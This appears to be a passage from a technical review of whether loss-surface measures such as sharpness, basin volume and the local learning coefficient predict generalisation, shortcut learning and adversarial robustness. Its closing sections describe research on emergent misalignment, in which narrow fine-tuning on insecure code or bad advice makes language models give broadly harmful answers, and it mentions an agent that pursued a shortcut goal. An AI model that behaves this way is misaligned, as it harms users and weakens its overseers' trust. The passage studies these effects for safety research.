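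With normalised outputs, sharpness separated models trained with parts of the network randomly switched off from those trained without this, but the split did not match the differences in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the largest errors on both familiar and shifted images.

The second collection consisted of CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI had pretrained on a very large set of images and captions, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not predict which models were most accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On all three shifted test sets, flatter models consistently made more errors, so choosing the flattest model would have been worse than choosing at random.

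#### BERT

For the third collection, the researchers picked 50 of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. These models provide a particularly direct test because almost all of the variation in their performance is on out-of-distribution data.

Kendall's $\tau$ between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on MNLI or on three parts of HANS. At a $\tau$ of 0.04, the sharper model has the higher error in 52% of pairs. With 50 models, two unrelated quantities would typically have a $\tau$ about 0.1 from zero, so this result is no better than chance. Juneja and colleagues also found a weak link, using another definition of sharpness.

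#### Small networks on CIFAR-10

Earlier studies had found that sharpness predicted generalisation well for small image classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered several possible reasons why their own results differed, including transformers, larger datasets and models that had not fully fitted their training data. They therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness and several perturbation sizes.

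Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks had lower test errors. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 with another. For transformers, it was as low as −0.68 without normalisation, and many models had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images.

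A small invented example shows how a measure can work within groups but fail overall.

| Model | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 6% |
| B | No | 2 | 7% |
| C | No | 3 | 8% |
| D | Yes | 4 | 3% |
| E | Yes | 5 | 4% |
| F | Yes | 6 | 5% |

Sharpness ranks the models perfectly within each group (A, B and C; D, E and F), but it gets all nine comparisons between the groups wrong, so the overall $\tau$ is $(6 - 9)/15 = -0.2$. The flattest model, A, has twice the error of D. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

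### Sharpness partly measures the learning rate

Much of the confusion comes from the learning rate, which scales the steps in training. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, which has curvature $a$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ by $(1 - \eta a)w$ at every step. The weight approaches the minimum only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 but only 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. If the curvature is higher than that, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weight moves further away.

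This calculation concerns plain curvature, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, in both kinds of CIFAR-10 network and in the CLIP models.

Whether a high learning rate helps depends on the task. It often improves a ResNet trained from random weights, so flatness correlates with better performance there. Fine-tuning CLIP with a high learning rate changes features that the model learned from a much larger and more varied dataset. Those features help it recognise sketches and renderings, so the fine-tuned model performs worse on such images even though it is flatter.

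A developer usually knows the learning rate already, so sharpness is useful only if it adds information beyond that. Batch size and momentum can have effects similar to the learning rate's, because they also change the amount of random noise in training. A study that varies all of these settings may mostly repeat the same comparison, even if it seems to test sharpness under many conditions.

Sharpness predicted performance better in the 2026 corruption benchmark by Nakai and colleagues. Its value early in training may provide different information from its value at the end.

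### The right definition depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a model simple enough that they could determine exactly whether a better definition of sharpness could solve the problem. The model, a *diagonal linear network*, predicts $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots$, where each coefficient is a product of two trainable weights, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$.

Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale, so that the loss is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. At a minimum, moving $u_i$ by $\delta$ changes $\beta_i$ by $v_i\delta$ and raises the loss by $v_i^2\delta^2$. The researchers chose a scale that removes the effect of how $\beta_i$ is split between its two weights. With $\delta = \rho\sqrt{|u_i|/|v_i|}$, the rise is

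$$v_i^2\rho^2\frac{|u_i|}{|v_i|} = \rho^2|u_iv_i| = \rho^2|\beta_i|.$$

The same holds for $v_i$ if we invert the ratio. Random perturbations of all the weights therefore give

$$S_{\text{avg}} = 2\rho^2\sum_i|\beta_i|.$$

In the worst case, with a limit of $\rho$ on the total length, the whole perturbation goes into the largest coefficient:

$$S_{\text{max}} = 2\rho^2\max_i|\beta_i|.$$

A model A with coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than a model B with (1, 1, 1, 1), because its coefficients sum to 3 rather than 4. B is flatter in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 1 rather than 3. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs affect the answer, but a small maximum is a better one if many inputs contribute about equally. Choosing between the two measures therefore requires some knowledge of the true relationship between the inputs and the answer.

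The result also depends on how the perturbations are scaled. If each perturbation is proportional to its weight, as in ordinary adaptive sharpness, the formulas contain $\beta_i^2$ instead of $|\beta_i|$. The sums are then 9 and 4, and B is flatter even on average.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these networks on a task with 200 true coefficients, 90% of which were zero. The average-case measure with the right scale had a $\tau$ of about 0.8 with the test loss, while worst-case sharpness could follow the opposite trend. They could pick the right measure because they had generated the data. For photographs or sentences, nobody knows which property of the solution corresponds to the sum.

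Researchers keep proposing new definitions of sharpness, though mostly for performance on familiar data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) compares measures on 1,152 models and finds that its own measure correlates more strongly with the generalisation gap than adaptive or worst-case sharpness does. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also reports better correlations than older measures, but its definition has an adjustable number, and the comparison uses the value that gave the highest correlation. Choosing that value requires the test losses, which a forecaster wouldn't have.

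*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) pairs sharpness with a measure of model complexity because neither may be enough alone. It notes that an earlier study of over 10,000 models tried two fixed formulas for combining them, with rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile. Small changes in training settings usually have little effect on a network's performance, so a measure that changes greatly in response is probably tracking something else.

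### Small changes to inputs and small changes to weights

For adversarial inputs, the reason to expect a connection is more direct. If a model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$, an attacker who raises $x$ by 10% changes the output exactly as raising $w$ by 10% would. A loss that changes little when $w$ changes should therefore change little under the attack. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation.

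The equivalence becomes much weaker in a deep network, where an altered image passes through many nonlinear layers. An attacker can also alter each image differently, while the same change in the weights applies to every image. In *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) instead measure flatness with respect to the input, as the steepest slope of the loss near a given example. Training a model to reduce that slope directly targets the loss's sensitivity to the attacker's changes.

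#### Flatness of the robust loss

The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which the training program attacks each image and trains the network on the altered version. The *robust loss* is the loss after the attack:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ell_i(x_i + \delta_i;\,\theta).$$

In the experiments below, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The robust loss often keeps falling on training images while it starts to rise on test images.

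Stutz and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with many variants of this defence. They perturbed the weights and measured how much the robust loss rose, using perturbations proportional to the size of each layer so that rescaling would not matter. The correlations with robust loss on test images were as follows:

| Surface and type of perturbation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Robust loss, average case | 0.85 |
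| Robust loss, worst case | 0.54 |
| Ordinary loss, average case | 0.27 |

Flatness of the robust loss was thus a good indicator, while flatness of the ordinary loss was a weak one. In adversarial training, the robust loss on the training images is the training loss, so the better indicator could in principle be measured on the training loss surface. The correlations in the table use test images, but flatness on training images also predicted robustness, if less clearly.

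Part of the link between flatness and robustness may come from the model's confidence. Stutz and colleagues point out that when the robust loss on ten categories is above about 2.3, the loss of a random guess, reducing it mostly makes wrong answers less confident. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly unsure, reduced average-case sharpness from 1.21 to 0.65 compared with standard adversarial training, but reduced the error under attack only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Training with automatic image augmentation gave a sharpness of 0.49 and an error of 54.0%, so a fairly small difference in flatness can accompany a much larger difference in error.

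#### A larger comparison

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, computed various measures on the training images of 1,344 CIFAR-10 models. The models varied in eight settings, including architecture, training method, batch size and the use of extra data. Standard worst-case sharpness had a $\tau$ of −0.07 with the robust generalisation gap when computed on clean images, and −0.22 when computed on attacked ones. An average-case measure had a $\tau$ of −0.36, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

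One flatness measure, derived from a family of generalisation bounds known as PAC-Bayes, did better. On attacked images, its correlation with the gap was 0.59. But the height of the surface, meaning the training loss on those same images, correlated more strongly with the gap, at −0.78. Models that fitted the attacked images more closely had larger gaps.

These results do not directly contradict those of Stutz and colleagues, who predicted the robust loss itself. Kim and colleagues predicted the gap between robust error on training images and on test images, which is zero for a model that an attacker always defeats. A measure that predicts this gap poorly might still predict robust accuracy. But Kim and colleagues' collection is much more varied, and its results show that sharpness is unreliable across training settings. When they varied one setting at a time, the average $\tau$ of worst-case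 sharpness on clean images ranged from −0.11 to 0.19, with standard deviations from 0.41 to 0.98.

#### How much protection flatness can give

Walter and colleagues worked out how much protection flatness guarantees against small changes to an image. They split a network into a final layer with weights $w$ and everything before it, which turns the image into a list of features. A small change to the image changes the features, and this has the same effect on the final layer's output as some change in $w$. The effect on the loss therefore depends on how flat the loss is in $w$.

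Suppose the attacker moves the image by at most $\delta$. Let $G$ be the largest factor by which the earlier layers can magnify that change, and let $r$ be the minimum length of the feature vector. For a model at a minimum, with $k$ categories and $m$ features, the rise in loss on an example is at most

$$\frac{\delta^2G^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,kmG^6,$$

where $\kappa$ is the relative sharpness of the final layer on that example. A flatter model has a smaller first term, so the guarantee improves. The second term does not depend on sharpness, so even a perfectly flat model has only a limited safe distance. That distance is proportional to $1/G^2$. If the earlier layers magnify changes ten times as much, it shrinks by a factor of 100.

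For networks with the usual classification loss, the sharpness has an exact formula:

$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2\left(\sum_j p_j(1 - p_j)\right)\left(\sum_i \phi_i^2\right).$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to category $j$, and $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$. With two categories, the middle factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided, 0.18 when it is 90% confident and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident. The formula does not include the correct label, so by this measure a model that is 99% confident in a wrong answer is as flat as one with the same weights and features that is 99% confident in the right answer.

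Walter and colleagues tested this by multiplying the final layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. For two categories whose scores differ by 2, a factor of 5 makes the model about 90 times as flat, because the higher confidence reduces sharpness more than the larger weights increase it. In their experiments, the loss of flatter versions stayed nearly constant for longer as an attack progressed, then rose suddenly. But multiplying all the scores by the same positive number cannot change which score is highest, so the flattened model gave the same answer to each attacked image as the original did, and the lower sharpness corrected no mistakes.

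They then ran a stronger attack and measured sharpness at the altered image after each step. Sharpness rose to a peak near the decision boundary, where the model was least certain. The model then became confident in the wrong category, and sharpness fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had named this region of flat but wrong answers. Flatness at the original image gives some indication of how far an attacker must go before the loss rises sharply, but it does not reveal the region beyond, where the model is confidently wrong.

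*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees that flatness can protect a model only within a limited distance, but argues that this may be enough to preserve a language model's abilities during further training. Fine-tuning tends to keep the weights inside the basin reached in pretraining, whereas an attacker searches for a way out of it.

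## When several solutions fit the training data equally well, does the surface show which one training will find?

The *volume hypothesis* concerns which solution training will find, whereas sharpness describes the surroundings of one it has already found. If many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and most of them produce the same kind of solution, training should usually find that kind. A similar result has been proved for Bayesian learning, and experiments on small networks partly support the hypothesis. But a solution that occupies a large volume of weight space need not be the one people want, and in some experiments the solutions with the most volume generalised worst.

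### Small differences in width, huge differences in volume

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as wide along every weight has $2^N$ times the volume, where $N$ is the number of weights. In a network with 110 million weights, like BERT, a minimum only 0.1% wider in every direction has about $10^{47{,}700}$ times the volume.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied this idea to Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated a chance of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to set the starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model. Training does much better than random sampling, so the hypothesis concerns only the relative volumes of solutions with low loss. On this view, the optimiser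 lowers the loss, and the architecture determines how many settings of the weights produce each behaviour. Simple behaviour leaves many weights free to vary, so it occupies a larger volume.

The two mirror-image solutions of the two-feature classifier have equal volume, so volume cannot predict which one training will find. The volume hypothesis can help only if the competing solutions differ in how tightly they constrain the weights.

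### The local learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume by how fast it shrinks. Take a solution $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. For small tolerances,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

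where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that has only a minor effect. The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it equivalently as

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

The LLC, $\lambda$, is the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance halves. If $\lambda = 10$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. A low LLC means near-optimal weights remain plentiful even when we require a very good fit.

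These examples have two weights each:

| Excess loss near the solution | Volume within tolerance $\epsilon$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | Proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | ½ |
| $100w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | One tenth of the previous volume | ½ |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | Proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | ½ |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | Roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}\log(1/\epsilon)$ | ½ |

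The first loss is a round bowl. In a bowl with $d$ weights, the LLC is always $d/2$, so it depends only on the number of weights. The other losses are *degenerate*, meaning that they have no curvature in some direction at the minimum. The last, from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, is zero on two lines that cross. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and both weights between −1 and 1, its near-optimal area is about 0.22, roughly 700 times that of the round bowl.

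The second and third examples show how the LLC differs from sharpness. One is 100 times as sharply curved as the other, but both have an LLC of ½, because curvature affects the constant $c$ and not the exponent. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the LLC either, so Dinh's objection to plain sharpness doesn't apply to the LLC.

### Free energy

The LLC matters because a Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all settings of the weights instead of picking one. It starts with a *prior* belief in each setting and multiplies it by the probability that setting gives to the training data. If the loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the $n$ training examples, the factor is $e^{-nL}$.

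Near a solution, weights whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum lose almost all their belief. The volume that counts is therefore roughly $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ if we ignore the logarithmic factor. Multiplying this by $e^{-nL}$ gives the total belief in the region. The *free energy* $F$ is minus the logarithm of that total, or approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n.$$

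A region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. The first term of the free energy is lower for solutions that fit the training data better, and the second is higher for solutions that occupy less of the parameter space.

With 1,000,000 training examples, $\log n \approx 13.8$. If one solution's LLC is 5 lower than another's, its second term is lower by $5 \times 13.8 \approx 69$. Its total loss can therefore be up to about 69 higher, or 0.00007 per example, before the other solution is favoured. If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of the solution with the lower LLC are about $n^5$, or $10^{30}$ to one.

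The balance changes with the amount of data, because the first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second grows only in proportion to $\log n$. Suppose a complicated rule has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but an LLC 5 higher.

| Training examples | Advantage of the complicated rule in fit | Its penalty for the higher LLC | Favoured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 46 | Simple |
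| 100,000 | 100 | 58 | Complicated |

The switch comes at about 54,500 examples, so a shortcut with a few exceptions in the training data could be favoured on a small dataset but not on a large one. If the training data contain no exceptions, as in the two-feature classifier, the first terms are equal and more data of the same kind never counts against the shortcut.

Researchers estimate the LLC of a trained network by adding random noise to gradient descent and letting the weights wander, with a pull that keeps them near the solution. The estimate is

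$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss while wandering} - L(w^*)\big),$$

where $\beta$, often $1/\log n$, controls how far the weights stray. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.002 would give an LLC of about 145. The estimate needs only the training loss at chosen weights, so it belongs on the first rung of the ladder.

### What the theorem proves

Watanabe's theorem also gives the expected error on new data, which is about $\lambda/n$ for a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over all possible weights in proportion to its belief in them. This error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, in natural-logarithm units. With a million examples, lowering the coefficient by 5 reduces the expected error by 0.000005.

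The result requires a smooth model that can represent the true process exactly, a large number of examples, and new data from the same distribution as the training data. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) states that the evidence linking generalisation to the local coefficient that researchers measure in actual networks is so far experimental.

Levine lists two larger gaps. Nobody has proved that gradient descent selects solutions as a Bayesian learner would. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the selected solution behaves as intended on OOD data, because a solution with a low LLC may rely on a shortcut.

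In a well-known example, an agent learned to play a video game in which the reward, a coin, was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Go right" and "go to the coin" fitted the training levels equally well, and the first may well be simpler.

Levine poses a one-dimensional version of this game as an open problem. The coin appears at a random position in a small fraction of the training levels, and the task is to calculate how often a trained network will follow the wrong rule. For linear models, the answer depends on how the input encodes the coin's position, not on the initial weights. For networks of finite width, the problem is open even with two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves in training.

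### Does training behave like random sampling?

Scherlis and Belrose think that training probably doesn't sample weights as a Bayesian learner would. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, so its results don't follow the Bayesian distribution within the bowl. They find a weaker claim more realistic: the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the starting distribution.

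Researchers have tested the volume hypothesis with *guess and check*, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. If volume explains generalisation, these networks should do about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that the guess-and-check networks did worse, but the method is so slow that they used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues later used methods from molecular simulation to estimate volumes with much more data. In many of their models, the largest share of low-loss weights generalised at least as well as networks trained by carefully optimised gradient descent.

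In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on two sets of small images. There were too many possible settings of the weights to count, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. They kept a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy was, and made the walk less likely to revisit combinations that had already come up often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show how many settings produce each one.

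Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training examples grew from 30 to 300 to 600. Volume therefore seems to explain more of the result when there is more data. There is at least one theoretical exception. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, random sampling generalises worse as the model gets wider. The paper describes this as the first case in which random sampling is provably worse than gradient descent.

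Pakman and colleagues also object to the hypothesis as an explanation. How well a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set, but a solution's volume, like any other measure of the training surface, does not depend on the test data.

### Measuring the volume of a single solution

The LLC describes how volume shrinks, but Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. Their method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's behaviour changes by more than a set amount. If it moves a distance $r$, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions.

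The average is hard to estimate because a few very long directions can dominate it. Suppose a region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 from its centre along half its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, so the boundary is almost always about 1.4 away. The region has the same volume as a ball of radius about 3.2, so a typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of about $10^{350}$. Scherlis and Belrose therefore choose directions that are more likely to be long, then correct for this choice. Their method needs information about each weight that Adam, a common optimiser, already stores. Scherlis and Belrose still don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

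One experiment compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, both trained on CIFAR-10. One had an extra training objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and had a smaller volume.

The main measurements used held-out images but did not need their labels. In an appendix, the same comparison on clean training images again gives a smaller volume for the poisoned network, although both networks perform almost identically on those images. The method belongs on the second rung because it measures changes in the outputs on training examples, not just the average loss.

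However, comparing volumes makes sense only between networks that fit the training data about equally well. Volume normally shrinks as a network learns, so judging by volume alone would rank an untrained network best. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit. The comparison also tests a failure that the researchers created deliberately, on images from the familiar distribution.

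#### Good solutions that occupy little space

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern for networks trained with additional wrong labels, but the opposite pattern for networks trained with additional correct ones. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks fitted the 1% sample, so each was a possible solution to training on that sample alone. They measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on the 1% sample stayed below 0.1.

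The network trained on 1% of the data had by far the largest volume and the worst test accuracy. The networks trained on more data were more accurate on the test set but had much smaller volumes, so training on the small sample almost never found them, although in principle it could have.

This result supports using the volume hypothesis to predict which solution training will find, but it contradicts the idea that the solution with the larger volume must generalise better. A small volume went with bad behaviour in the poisoning experiments and with unusually good behaviour here. A small volume therefore suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to find a solution, but it doesn't show whether the solution behaves well.

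More data changes which solution has the largest volume. Fan and colleagues found that adding examples shrank almost all volumes, but those of poorly generalising solutions shrank faster. The forecast failed in some cases on modular arithmetic and on a simple task of separating two spirals, where training found solutions with less volume than those from larger datasets. The volume around a single trained network may not reflect how common its kind of solution is, because many small regions can together occupy more space than one large region.

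### Grokking as a move to a larger region

*Grokking* is a delayed jump in test performance. A network first memorises its training examples while doing badly on others, and much later, with almost no change in training accuracy, starts to get the others right. The standard example is modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 53, $31 + 40 = 18$. The network trains on some pairs of numbers and must work out the rest.

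Both the memorising and the generalising network fit the training pairs, so basin volume might explain why training eventually moves from memorising to generalising. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the memorising solution lies in a basin with a higher LLC. A Bayesian learner would therefore favour the generalising solution, but gradient descent may need a long time to reach it.

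They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons from 100 random seeds and tracked the LLC during training. After the networks had memorised the training examples, the LLC rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed. The LLC curve closely resembled the validation loss curve, although it was calculated from the training data alone. Total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, followed the LLC until the jump in accuracy was complete, then began to rise while the LLC continued to fall. The loss surface was becoming more sharply curved in some directions while near-optimal weights became more plentiful, as measured by the LLC.

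The fall in the LLC was measured and doesn't follow from the paper's formulas. With modulus $p$ and $K$ hidden neurons, the formulas give upper bounds of $pK/2$ for the memorising stage and $K(3p-1)/2$ for the generalising stage. For the network above, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the bound is higher for the generalising solution. The first formula treats the first layer as fixed. The second assumes a solution with no special structure, an assumption that Cullen and colleagues say can overestimate the LLC of a trained network. Their experiments did confirm that the final LLC grows in proportion to $p$ and $K$.

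Other researchers have estimated the total volume of all solutions with a given training loss and test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger volumes were associated with better generalisation on arithmetic, tables, images and language, with a particularly strong effect in grokking. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that generalising solutions occupy much more volume than memorising ones, and that the accessible volume does not collapse between them. The delay between memorising and generalising in grokking would then arise because the slope of the loss is very small once the network has memorised the examples, so training moves slowly. In that case, volume may indicate which kind of solution training will reach, but not how long it will take.

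Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the volume around the network shrank steadily during grokking. But the studies measured different things. Fan and colleagues estimated the size of one region at a fixed loss threshold, Cullen and colleagues measured how quickly volume shrinks near the minimum, and the work on total volume counted all regions of the same kind. A region with a low LLC can still be small at a given threshold if its remaining directions are steep, and the rising curvature at the end of Cullen and colleagues' runs is consistent with this. Whether grokking leads to a "larger" solution therefore depends on how size is defined.

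All these experiments test models on unseen examples of the same task. They show that the training loss surface can reveal a change from memorising to generalising, but they don't test whether the new rule still works when the data distribution shifts.

### Using the LLC to choose between two rules

Wang and Murfet did test behaviour on OOD data. Their small transformers classified strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. For example, (()()) is correctly nested, while ))(( is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers, so a model could fit the data perfectly either by learning the intended rule, Nested, or by only checking that the numbers match, a shortcut called Equal-Count.

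The excluded strings show which rule a model has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them. Most models trained on the original data used Equal-Count, and mean accuracy on the excluded strings was 31%.

The researchers wanted to change these proportions without including any of the excluded strings in training. If training favours the solution with the lower LLC, raising the LLC of one rule should make the other more common. They estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change the LLC at Nested and Equal-Count solutions, and called these responses $\chi^{N}$ and $\chi^{EQ}$. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change in a string's weight for promoting Nested is proportional to

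$$\chi^{EQ} - \chi^{N}.$$

A string thus gets more weight if it makes the shortcut more complex and leaves the intended rule alone.

Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and at most points along the string the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the training data gives no direct evidence of which rule is right. For each type, Wang and Murfet made a dataset with extra strings of that type and trained 100 new models on it.

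| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, especially Nested | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned the shortcut. This is the strongest evidence in this area that the training surface can help predict OOD behaviour, because the researchers worked out the direction of the change before producing it by retraining.

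The "almost equal" strings also moved accuracy in the intended direction. They were supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but they lowered the LLC of both rules. The gap between the two rules still moved in favour of Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation did not hold because it assumes tiny changes to the data, and they made larger ones.

The added strings may also have affected learning in a simpler way. An "almost nested" string looks correctly nested until the end, so a model must compare the totals to reject it, which may teach counting. In many "almost equal" strings, a model can detect too many closing brackets early on, a check that is part of the nested rule. The change in LLC could accompany this effect without causing it.

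The original training data produced a mixture of rules. A Bayesian learner with a large dataset would instead learn the same rule almost every time if the two rules had equal loss but even modestly different LLCs. So either the two LLCs were very close, or other factors, such as the initial weights, also influenced the outcome.

The method also needed OOD labels at the start. Wang and Murfet used 30 models with known accuracies on the excluded strings to find out which solutions followed which rule. Someone with only the training surface might see two kinds of solution and estimate which is more likely, but would not know which one is correct.

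### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model can favour a clearly unwanted solution. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained chatbot to write insecure code, and it then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly, is called *emergent misalignment*. Later experiments produced it by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

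A model trained on bad financial advice could fit the data in at least two ways. It could give bad advice only about finance (the narrow solution) or become harmful in general (the broad solution). Both can have low loss on the training examples, which are all about finance. In practice, fine-tuning usually finds something close to the broad solution.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the loss surface in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't give them a narrow solution to study, so they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They could then compare the two solutions in two ways:

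- *Efficiency* is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model. Suppose the broad solution reaches a loss of 1 with a change of length 1, while the narrow solution needs a change of length 2. The broad solution is more efficient, and training that starts from the original model has less far to go.
- *Stability* is how little the loss rises when one adds random changes of the same size to both solutions, much as with low average-case sharpness.

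The broad solution did better on both measures, plausibly because the model can produce harmful answers by strengthening a general tendency it already has, whereas for the narrow solution it must also learn when not to give them. Researchers can compute both measures from the training loss alone, but to find the narrow solution they needed prompts on other subjects and had to decide which behaviour to preserve. Once they know about both solutions, they can use the method to explain why training found the broad one, but it might not have revealed the danger beforehand.

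*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the two behaviours share internal mechanisms. It identifies a set of directions in the model's activations associated with the character that the model adopts. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model didn't learn the narrow task either, scoring zero for following the narrow behaviour compared with 0.902 without the block. Stopping the weights from changing along the same directions had almost no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7% in the control, so training could evidently produce the broad behaviour through other weight changes.

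#### Lower training loss, more misalignment

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that fitted the narrow data well without making the model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. Other language models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions for harmlessness and alignment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

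In most cases, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the falling loss, so each halving of the loss lowered the alignment score by about the same amount. For example, if the score fell from 80 to 70 when the loss went from 2 to 1, it would fall to about 60 at a loss of 0.5. The pattern was less clear for some combinations of model and dataset, such as Phi-4 trained on financial advice, where the loss dropped quickly and then stayed almost level.

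The text and appendix describe the loss in these plots as the loss on the training data, although the axis label, "Eval final loss", might suggest held-out data. The plots comparing learning-rate schedules also use the training data, with the loss on a logarithmic scale. The relationship therefore uses information from the first rung, though it concerns the height of the surface rather than its shape.

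Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule during training on financial advice to see whether a different path would lead to a better solution. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score than the other. A large difference in score would suggest that the better run had found a different, less misaligned minimum.

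On the original set of 24 questions, the largest such difference was 16 to 17 points. On larger sets it shrank to about 1.5 to 4 points, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage came from having few questions. Training loss still predicted the score fairly well. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful requests (about 71% of the variance) and 0.51 on 200 general questions (about 26%).

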